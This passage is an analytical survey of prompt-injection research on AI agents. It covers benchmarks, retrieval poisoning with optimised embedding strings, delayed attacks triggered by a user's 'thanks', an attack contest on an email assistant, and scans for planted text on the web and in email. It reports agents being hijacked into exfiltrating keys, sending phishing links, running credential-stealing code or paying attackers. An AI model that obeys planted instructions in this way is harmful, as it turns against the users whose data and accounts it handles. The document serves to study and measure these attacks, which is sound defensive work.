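*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for web agents, which click and type on websites as a person would. It uses working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. Evtimov and colleagues objected that earlier tests often gave attackers control of a whole page, so they limited their attackers to what an ordinary member of the site can do, such as opening an issue or posting a comment. The 21 attacker goals include deleting a project and sending its access keys to an outside site.

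The attacker's powers are realistic, but the test program first directs the agent to a page that contains the planted instruction. In the two GitLab tasks in *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on confining browser agents, the user tells the agent to go to the address of the attacker's own issue and either comment on it or upvote it.

In each run, Evtimov and colleagues counted the agent as hijacked if it left the user's task to begin the attacker's. They separately recorded whether it completed the attacker's goal.

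| Model | Began following the planted text | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed, as a share of those that began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

Across the agents tested, rates ranged from 16 to 86% for starting and 0 to 17% for finishing. The table's percentages fit 84 runs per model, which would make GPT-4o's 1.2% a single run. The researchers attribute the gap to the agents' limited abilities. A goal such as creating an access key and sending it out takes several correct steps, so the protection from those limits weakens as agents improve.

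Evtimov and colleagues call the lower figure "end-to-end", but their tests start with the agent already on its way to the poisoned page, so the figure is still a conditional success rate. An attacker who opens an issue on a real project also has to wait for somebody to send an agent there.

#### Making the agent read more closely

An agent can also visit a page without needing the text on it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that an agent can post the comment required by WASP without reading the issue's description, where the text is planted. They found that the original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so they changed the task to make the agent read the description and choose its comment based on whether the issue mentioned critical data loss.

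They also replaced a conspicuous issue title and had a second model rewrite failed attacks for up to five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 then carried out the attacker's goal in 17% of runs, plus or minus 8 percentage points. Because they made all these changes together, the result doesn't show how much the forced reading contributed.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) classes WASP's tasks as not requiring the planted text, and counts 168 cases in the original suite, including different phrasings and formats. Its extended version of the suite includes two "buried comment" variants, one on each site. An agent could more easily miss a buried comment, which is closer to what happens on a busy forum.

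### Benchmarks from autumn 2026

The newest designs describe the assumption more openly, and one loosens it. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converts existing tests of agents' everyday ability into prompt injection tests. It records an agent doing a task with no attack present, and a model then searches the recording for places where an outsider could have planted text.

Some of these places hold information that the task needs, such as a bill the agent must read in order to pay it. Others hold content the agent comes across by accident, such as an unrelated email in its search results. The second kind is like Marta's case, where she asks about her suppliers and the stranger's email turns up with theirs. Of the 183 attacks, 94 used text the task needed and 89 used text the agent came across by accident.

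Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases on a set of personal-assistant tasks, 45.9% on customer service and 44.4% on command-line work. On the personal-assistant tasks, where the researchers compared the two placements, average success was similar for both. An attacker whose email is irrelevant to the user's request may therefore succeed about as often as one whose document the task depends on, provided the agent reads the planted text in each case.

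MetaPI doesn't measure whether the agent would come across the planted text. It places attacks only in text that the agent encountered in a recorded run, so an email that the search passed over is never tested. The agent then runs again with the attacker's text in place, and might take a different route. If it missed the text on that run, the result would count the same as if it had read the text and ignored it.

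*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who falsify something in the user's own task instead of giving the agent a new one. In the paper's example, an agent is settling a refund for which the platform's records authorise $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask and, as the paper acknowledges, can't ensure that a run reaches the decision he wants to influence. The evaluation pairs each attack with a task that does reach that decision and measures success "given that alignment". The success rate averaged 17.0% across five models, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

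They also had a model label what happened to the planted text in a subset of the runs:

| What the agent did with the planted text, without a defence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 12.9% | 12.0% |
| Explicitly resisted it | 25.1% | 44.3% |
| Showed no reaction to it | 61.5% | 43.4% |
| Remainder: text absent or run incomplete | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The last row is 100% minus the other rows. The text therefore reached the agent in practically every run, and the researchers designed the test this way. With Progent, however, the defence that restricts an agent's tools, the text was absent from 13.1 to 15.6% of runs because blocked actions sent the agent off its usual path. A defence can thus lower the reading rate by accident, and a reader who saw only the overall attack success rate would wrongly conclude that it had made the model harder to fool.

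One test scores noticing the text separately from acting on it. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an agent as having perceived an instruction hidden in an image if it states the instruction during the run. But the task tells the agent to open the page and inspect the image, including for a hidden text cue. The score therefore measures whether a model can make out the text when told to look, not how likely it is to look unprompted.

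### Developers' own figures and the number of attempts

Developers discuss their own prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Evtimov and colleagues complained in 2025 that many benchmarks, especially those that major developers use before a launch, were not public. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's description of where the planted text was and how many tries the attacker had.

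The chance that an attack succeeds at least once can rise sharply with the number of attempts. At the 0.09% success rate Trajectory Labs found for Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 8.6% of the time. At the 19.03% rate it found for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 65% of the time.

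Researchers also allow extra tries less visibly. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes counted a case as a success if any of four wordings worked, which raised their success rates by about ten points. Wang, Xiang and colleagues let a model revise each attack for up to 12 rounds before the final run.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker less if the agent may not read them. If an injection succeeds 19.03% of the time when read, and the agent reads one email in ten, each email has a 1.9% chance of success. Five emails together have about a 9% chance, compared with 65% for an agent that reads all five.

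### Why researchers assume that the agent reads the text

Whether an email assistant reads a stranger's message depends on what the user asks, what other mail she has and how the assistant searches. A developer can't change most of that, but can train the model to ignore planted instructions. The attack's success rate among runs where the model read the planted text measures whether that training worked. Comparisons between models should also be limited to those runs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four environments and judged them by the same rules. If some of those models had often overlooked the planted text, they would have looked safer than models that read it and refused to follow it.

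Tests would also need many more runs if they didn't assume that the agent reads the planted text. If the agent read it in only 5% of cases, a full pass through AgentDojo's 629 original cases would include about 31 in which the model faced an attack, so researchers would need 20 times as many runs to learn as much about the model.

A cautious defender may also prefer to assume the worst case, in which the agent reads the planted text. An attacker can get his text read more often by covering many subjects in one email, as Ravia's group did, or by writing to more people, so a firm can't count on it going unread. Some researchers go further and assume that the model also follows the planted instructions. Nikolić and colleagues suppose that an attacker whose text enters a model's input can dictate its output. *ceLLMate* replaces the hijacked agent with scripts that carry out WASP's attacker goals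 directly. Assuming that the attack succeeds is a sensible way to test a defence that limits what an agent can do, because such a defence should hold even when the model has failed.

The assumption that the agent reads the planted text is accurate for some real deployments. Zenity's copy of McKinsey's agent started on every new email, and an assistant will almost certainly read a file that its user has uploaded. In these cases, the success rate given that the agent reads the text is close to the end-to-end rate, unless a filter blocks the text first.

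### What the assumption hides

A benchmark that always shows the model the planted text can rank the wrong attack as the most dangerous. Suppose one email succeeds 50% of the time when read but suits only one rare question, so the assistant reads it in 2% of cases. Another succeeds only 20% of the time when read but covers ten office subjects, so the assistant reads it in 20% of cases. The benchmark would score the first at 50% and the second at 20%, but their end-to-end success rates are 1% and 4%. Attackers who depend on a search have to write for the search as well as the model, and a program that rewrites planted text only to raise the benchmark score may make it harder to find.

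Defences that keep planted text away from the model are also hard to judge this way. Reddy and Gujral's suggested default of answering from internal sources would make an agent fail a benchmark in which every task needs the outsider's text, even though it would protect Marta on many other questions. Nikolić and colleagues offer a partial remedy with ten simulated websites of ten tasks each. Half the tasks require reading other users' content. Their defence hides such content from the agent, and agents using it could still do both kinds of task. They planted no attacks on these sites, though, so this part of their work measures only usefulness.

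The results are a worst case only for whether the agent reads the planted text, and they can still understate the danger if the attacks are weak. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that several defences with near-zero attack success on benchmarks such as AgentDojo did much worse against attacks that a model had refined for each case. *ceLLMate* criticises WASP for using fixed attacks, which rarely reach their goals.

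#### Attacks that wait for the user's next message

Most benchmark runs end when the agent finishes one task. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that AgentDojo did not yet cover users who give an agent several tasks in a row, where planted text could tell the agent to wait for a suitable task. The smart-home attack through Gemini waited for the victim to say "thanks", so it would have counted as a failure in a run that stopped before her reply.

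Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested delayed prompt injections by running AgentDojo's environments with two user messages. The first gives the agent a harmless task, such as summarising email, that leads it to a document with planted text. The second contains the word or request that triggers the planted instructions. The study used 896 pairs of attacks with the same goal and document, where one attack in each pair told the agent to act at once and the other told it to wait.

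Across seven models, the waiting version led to the harmful action in 16.5% of cases on average, compared with 2.4% for the immediate version. The waiting version's highest rate was 34.2%, on a commercial model that refused the immediate version outright. Closing remarks such as "thanks" and "bye" worked best as triggers. In smaller trials on nine products, including Codex, Claude Code and Google Assistant, the waiting version worked in 43 to 83% of 30 attempts per product. The immediate version worked in at most one of 30.

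A waiting attack requires more of the victim, who has to say the right thing after the agent has read the text. It can still be the better choice for the attacker. If Marta thanked her assistant in only half of her conversations, the 16.5% rate would fall to about 8%, still more than three times the rate for the immediate version. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that models and filters miss delayed instructions because their developers trained them on instructions to act immediately.

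The second message always contains the trigger in these tests, so the 16.5% assumes both that the agent reads the planted text and that the user's reply includes the trigger. The researchers also describe attacks that wait for a particular person, kind of work or date, but did not test them. An attacker who will accept any victim can use a trigger that nearly everyone uses, but a trigger that names the firm's accountant would limit the attack to that person and make it harder to notice.

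### Which kinds of victim involvement the benchmarks cover

| Kind of involvement | Closest tests | What the researchers fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No one acts | Wu and colleagues' test of email applications; Wang and colleagues' test of assistants that offer help unasked | A message arrives, or the user has a decision to make, in every run |
| Ordinary question | AgentDojo, InjecAgent, MetaPI | The user's question brings up the planted text |
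| Handling the planted item | WASP, some tasks in AgentDojo | The user names the attacker's item |
| Following a link | None | |
| Approval | None for permission requests; Wang and colleagues have simulated users accept or reject a recommendation | The assistant may make one proposal per run |

AgentDojo belongs in two rows because its tasks vary. Some users ask about a day's appointments without naming one, while others choose the item themselves, as when they ask the agent to pay the bill in a named file. If the attacker wrote that file, the case resembles Zenity's attack through an uploaded document. AgentDojo's overall rate combines both kinds of request, although a real attacker would have to rely on a search or a guess in the first and on the victim's trust in the second.

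Few tests cover agents that start on their own, but this gap matters least. Such an agent reads whatever triggers it, so results from the other benchmarks should carry over fairly well.

None of these benchmarks includes a user who decides whether to click an attacker's link. Their rates also don't apply to attacks such as SearchLeak after the user clicks, because the model then receives the attacker's text as the user's own request.

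User approval is missing for a different reason. InjecAgent counts an attack as successful when the agent chooses the harmful tool, and MetaPI counts the request for a tool call even if the call never runs, so both record a success before a user could refuse. Studies of approval give some idea of the difference this makes. If MetaPI's 50.0% success rate on personal-assistant tasks held in a product that asks for approval, and users accepted harmful commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, 43% of attacks would succeed. At the acceptance rate of Yan's participants, who read plainly worded requests, 20% would succeed.

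## How likely the agent is to read the planted text, and what that does to attack success

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo put the planted text where the agent will come across it. In two other studies, the planted text had to compete with other documents to reach the model. Well-prepared attackers in both studies could get their text read nearly every time, but they knew in advance what the user would ask.

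### Getting into the top five results

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran tests on 11 public document collections used to compare search systems. The collections cover subjects such as finance, medicine and encyclopaedia facts, and each holds between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each collection, the researchers used 100 questions and planted one item per question. The search compared embeddings, and an attempt succeeded if the planted item was among the top five results.

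When the item contained only the attacker's instructions, it never reached the top five in any collection. Putting the user's question in front of the instructions helped in some collections but not enough in others. In a collection of debating arguments, it worked about 20% of the time. The third version began with a short string of words, chosen by a program to bring the item's embedding closer to the question's. The table shows how often this version reached the top five.

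| Length of the added string | Average over 11 collections | Lowest collection | Highest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 tokens | 28.4% | 0.4% | 94.0% |
| 5 tokens | 63.0% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 10 tokens | 94.1% | 74.0% | 100% |

With ten tokens, the planted item reached the top five at least 97% of the time in eight collections, and 74.0%, 77.5% and 87.6% of the time in the other three.

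The attack succeeded more often when the genuine documents matched the question less closely. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In the collection with the lowest success rate, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. In a nutrition collection where the attack always worked, the average was about 0.64.

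The 0% result applies to text that is only about the attacker's instructions, so it doesn't show that an email like EchoLeak's, which covered many office subjects, would go unread. However, looking like business correspondence isn't enough to get an email retrieved. An earlier study of a self-copying email worm padded its messages with general descriptions of companies, and Chang and colleagues found that such messages had practically no chance of being retrieved in their tests.

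### What the attacker has to know

The high rates depend on the attacker using the same embedding model as the victim's search. Chang and colleagues tested mismatched models on the finance collection. Strings made with a small open model from the Qwen family reached the top five only 10% of the time when the search used an OpenAI model. Strings made with the OpenAI model averaged 74% across the models tested. An attacker can therefore improve his odds by choosing the model well, but he can't test the result without access to a similar system.

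The position of the string can matter too. With OpenAI's model, a string that worked 80% of the time at the start of a text almost never worked 20 tokens further in, though most of the other models still retrieved the text more than half the time. Some mail systems might add the sender's name and subject line before the body when they compute an embedding, which would move the attacker's string by about 20 tokens. Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

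The attacker also has to know what the user will ask, though not the exact wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions, the retrieval rate fell by less than ten percentage points in most collections. Preparing an item for one question cost as little as $0.21 in embedding-model fees, so an attacker could cover 100 questions for about $21. But sending 100 emails to one person would be more conspicuous, and the attacker would still have to guess which questions to cover.

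These results also apply only to searches that rely on embeddings alone. Some systems also match keywords, or use a second model to re-rank the search results. Chang and colleagues didn't test such systems, which they say could make the attack less effective.

### The 80% result for email

Chang and colleagues then tested complete attacks on a mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the former energy company. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions based on the mailbox owner's history and planted one email for each. An agent searched the mailbox and could also send email, look up contacts and run code. They repeated each experiment five times.

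The table gives the results for emails that combined the user's question with an added string. The search returned the planted email in at least 98% of cases in every test, so these success rates are close to the rates for only the cases where the email was returned.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an email the user asked for | 84% | 74% |
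| Email a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals a login key, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run code that steals a login key, with a team of agents | 80% | 36% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% comes from the last row and applies only to GPT-4o working in a team. A single GPT-4o agent ran the code in only 2% of cases. The researchers suggest that the team's code-running agent trusts what its teammates send and never sees the email or the user's request.

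The paper's introduction says this attack works "with zero user interaction", which can only mean that the user did nothing after asking the agent for help. In the test, the user asks the agent to check her email about an ordinary question, such as the process for confirming a deal with a broker, and to summarise what it finds. The planted email would have no effect without this request. The abstract more accurately says that the attack worked when a user made a natural request to summarise emails.

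The email tests were also easier for the attacker than most of the document collections. In four of the five tests with GPT-4o, repeating the user's question in the planted email was enough to put it in the top five results every time, even though the agents often shortened the question before searching. One agent turned a full sentence about the number and types of daily deal discrepancies into a search for "deal discrepancies". The result suggests that knowing the question matters more than any special preparation when little in the victim's own mail competes with the planted email.

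Chang and colleagues also tested the attacks by giving the agents the planted text directly, as a benchmark would. The team of GPT-4o agents ran the code 58% of the time in this test, compared with 80% when the attack had to go through the search. The researchers think that text that matches the question better may also be more persuasive. But the 58% figure varied a lot between repeats (plus or minus 18 points), and the team of GPT-4o-mini agents showed the opposite pattern, running the code 54% of the time when given the text directly and 36% when the attack went through the search. A test that skips the search can apparently either overstate or understate an attack's success.

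### A contest that recorded whether each email was read

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Microsoft researchers were among the main organisers. Each entry was one email meant to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. Participants sent 370,724 entries in the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025.

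In all four scenarios, the simulated user asked the same thing every time:

- In the first, she asked for a summary of her two most recent emails, one of which was always the attacker's.
- In the second, she asked for a summary of the ten most recent, again always including the attacker's.
- In the third, she asked about a project called Zenith, and the assistant searched the mailbox for the ten most relevant emails.
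- The fourth worked like the third, but she asked about a budget, and the attacker had to steal a figure from another email.

The organisers recorded how far each entry got. The counts below cover all four scenarios and are rounded.

| Stage | Entries | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 371,000 | |
| Put in front of the model | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not caught by a filter | 180,000 | 50% |
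| Assistant called the tool for sending email | 7,200 | 4% |
| Message addressed to the right recipient | 6,100 | 85% |
| Message had the right content | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of the entries succeeded. The model read nearly all of the entries, partly because the first two scenarios guaranteed that it would. The roughly 9,000 unread entries must all have come from the two scenarios with a search. If those two scenarios received half of all entries, the model read about 95% of the entries in them. If they received a quarter, it read about 90%.

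Those rates are high because the organisers gave participants a lot of help. Participants knew the subject of the user's question and how the search worked. After each entry, they could see on the contest website whether the assistant had retrieved their email, and there was no penalty for failing. Some used the subject line to make their email more relevant to the search. A stranger writing to Marta's firm would not know which project she was about to ask about, and would not find out whether her assistant had read his email.

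Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many entries a team made before its first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a judge, though teams varied enormously. The search didn't make the attack harder, as teams facing the classifier needed about 46 attempts in the Zenith scenario and 157 in the simplest one. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because teams often started with the simpler scenarios and reused what they had learned.

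The success rate of under 1% could understate or overstate the risk from real attacks. Some participants sent entries only to see how a defence would react, which lowered the rate. But a real attacker would have no feedback to learn from, and a firm would probably notice someone sending it 89 strange emails.

A second phase in spring 2025 had stronger defences but used only the first two scenarios. The assistant always read the email in those scenarios, so this phase provides no further evidence on how often an assistant reads the planted text.

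### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a complete attack succeeds is a product of the chances of its steps:

end-to-end success = delivered × read × obeyed × approved × data out

Each factor is the chance that a step works, given that all the earlier ones have worked. If the agent doesn't ask for approval, the approval factor is 1. If the agent starts whenever an email arrives, the reading factor is close to 1. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that these attacks may work without direct input from the user.

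Suppose a stranger emails 50 employees of Marta's firm, guesses wrong about the embedding model, and gets his email read by 10% of their assistants. Suppose also that an assistant that reads it obeys 80% of the time. If every email arrives, no approval is needed and the data always gets out, the chance of success per target is

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8%

and the chance of at least one success among the 50 is

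1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%

If an attack that fails with 92% of its targets is sent to 50 people, it will work on four of them on average and is almost certain to work on at least one.

The 10% was measured on finance questions with a particular pair of embedding models, and the 80% in a separate experiment on a team of GPT-4o agents working on an energy trader's mailbox. Multiplying them assumes that an agent is equally likely to obey the email however it came to read it. The contest suggests that steps can affect one another. Assistants called the tool for 19% of the emails that filters caught but only 4% of those that filters missed, so wording that gets past a filter tends to be less effective on the model.

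The chance of obeying varies most between models. The table keeps the reading rate at 10% and changes one other thing at a time.

| Change | Success per target | At least one success among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (80% obeyed) | 8% | 98% |
| The user must also approve, and accepts as often as Yan's participants did (40.3%) | 3.2% | 81% |
| 22.8% obeyed: GPT-5 on attacks from the contest | 2.3% | 68% |
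| 2% obeyed: GPT-5.2 on new attacks modelled on the contest's | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.09% obeyed: Trajectory Labs' tests of Anthropic's latest models | 0.009% | 0.4% |

The attacks in the last two rows were not tuned to the models they were used against, and a persistent attacker would probably do better. Still, raising the reading rate from 10% to 100% can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most ten, while the models here differ almost 900-fold in how often they follow planted instructions. A low reading rate is therefore weak protection for an assistant that usually follows them, and adds little for one that almost never does.

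The 98% also assumes that the 50 results are independent, which is doubtful when everyone at the firm uses the same assistant. Suppose a filter has a 50% chance of detecting the email, as in the contest. If detection were independent for each employee, the chance of success per target would fall to 4% and the chance of at least one success to 87%. But if the filter gives the same result for identical emails, it stops all 50 or none, and the chance of at least one success is about 49%.

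### One person who keeps asking

A planted email stays in the mailbox, so each new question that covers older mail gives it another chance. If each question has a probability *r* of bringing up the email, the chance that the assistant has read it at least once after *m* questions is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

With *r* at 10% and an 80% chance of obeying each time, the numbers rise quickly:

| Questions asked | Email read at least once | Attack succeeded at least once |
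|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 20 | 88% | 81% |

Someone who asks one question each working day would reach the last row in about a month. Ravia's group had a working version of EchoLeak about four months before Microsoft completed its fix, so an attacker who found the flaw at the same time could have waited that long.

However, real questions are not random draws. An employee who asks the same thing every morning will get much the same results each time, so if the search misses the email on Monday, it will probably miss it again on Tuesday. Employees in different jobs also ask about different subjects. Suppose half the staff ask questions that bring up the email 20% of the time, and the other half never ask about its subject. The average is still 10% per question, but after 20 questions each, only 49% of the assistants would have read the email, compared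 with 88% in the table. Further questions would hardly raise that figure, because the other half never ask about the subject.

The figures in the right-hand column are probably also too high. A model that ignored an email once may well ignore it again, since the text hasn't changed. If it always treated the same email the same way, the attack would have succeeded with 70% of users after 20 questions instead of 81%.

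### One target or fifty

An attacker who needs one particular person still has an 8% chance per email, so the 98% does not apply to him. If the emails succeed or fail independently, he would need to send that person nine for a better-than-even chance and 28 for a 90% chance.

The same is true if the attacker needs data that only a few people can reach. If three of the 50 employees have access to the firm's bank details, his chance of succeeding with at least one of them is 22%.

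A targeted attacker can make up for this by learning about the victim. Suppose a former colleague knows that Marta asks her assistant every Monday which invoices are overdue. He can write an email to match that question, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that her assistant would then be very likely to read it. If the reading rate rose from 10% to nearly 100%, his chance of success would rise from 8% to nearly 80%. The near-perfect retrieval rates in their study apply much better to this kind of attacker than to a stranger who has to guess what Marta will ask.

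An attacker who sends a mass mailing doesn't need this knowledge, but a mail filter can spot identical messages to 50 colleagues more easily than a single message.

### Planted text on the web

Researchers can count planted text on public web pages much more easily than they can see which agents read it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for some 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed cases on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 124,000.

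An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about once every three and a half years. Agents at a large firm that together opened 100,000 pages a day would find five or six a week. In the researchers' full data set, which also includes cases from two other sources, about 70% of the planted text was in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. An agent that works from what appears on the screen would miss that text.

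Site owners added about 81% of the cases in Common Crawl, and only 1.8% came from users' comments. Much of this text therefore wasn't written by attackers in the usual sense. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Other instructions were meant to protect a site's content, identify AI visitors or improve a company's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues then gave pages with planted text to 13 models in 5,200 trials and asked for summaries. Smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. At the 8% rate, agents at the large firm would follow about one planted instruction every two weeks, usually causing a nuisance rather than a theft.

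The count is probably too low for the more dangerous kind of text. Many successful emails in the LLMail-Inject contest read like ordinary requests from colleagues, and a search for known phrases would miss a web page written that way. Agents also follow search results, which attackers can manipulate, rather than choosing pages at random.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, both found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers raised their pages in the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. One page posed as software documentation and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and contained instructions for agents to treat it as the genuine one.

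Zscaler tested its own agent on the pages with 26 models, and four made the payment. The text could therefore work on some current models, but Zscaler's researchers acted as the victim and made sure the agent reached the page. Two models accepted the imitation site as genuine, but only when they had no reference to the real one.

Google ran its own scan of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, advice to AI readers and attempts to promote businesses. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, and its scan left out most social media.

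According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), the security company Forcepoint found more ambitious examples in the same month. One contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, meant for agents that can spend money. Like Google, Forcepoint found no evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but several sites had the same wording, which suggests that their owners used shared tools.

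### Planted text in email

Email matters more for most of the attacks in this field, but outsiders can't search other people's mailboxes, so the evidence comes from companies that filter email for their customers. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that Sublime Security saw a few dozen distinct cases in one week in which phishing emails contained large amounts of text too small for people to read. One email included a whole romance novel. The text was meant to make an AI spam filter classify the message as harmless.

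This text contains no instructions, so it's a borderline case of prompt injection. It is still a good example of an attack with a reading rate close to 100%, since a spam filter examines every message without being asked. Sublime's engineer said, "We did not see it work".

In October 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, relayed findings from the security company Barracuda about emails that do address AI assistants. These phishing emails contain hidden instructions and are designed to manipulate both the recipient and her assistant. If Marta doesn't fall for the email, the attack may still reach her assistant when she asks for a summary of her inbox. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

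### Whether any victim's agent has obeyed

The web studies and Sublime's report show that people are planting text, but the researchers did not observe a victim's agent obeying it. Models followed instructions found on the live web only in trials run by Khodayari and colleagues or by Zscaler. The unauthorised release of Cline may be a real case, but its cause has not been confirmed.

This is weak evidence that such attacks fail, because a web archive shows what is on a page but not what an agent did after reading it. The companies that run the assistants have those records, but they publish little from them beyond statements such as Microsoft's that it had no evidence of anyone using EchoLeak. Victims may not know they were attacked either, as few of Li and colleagues' participants noticed that their agent had been hijacked.

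The small number of known attempts also doesn't lower the estimates for an attack that someone tries. If attackers are rare, Marta's firm is less likely to receive a planted email this year, but that changes only the first factor in the product. Once the email has arrived, the chance that her assistant reads and obeys it doesn't depend on how common such emails are.
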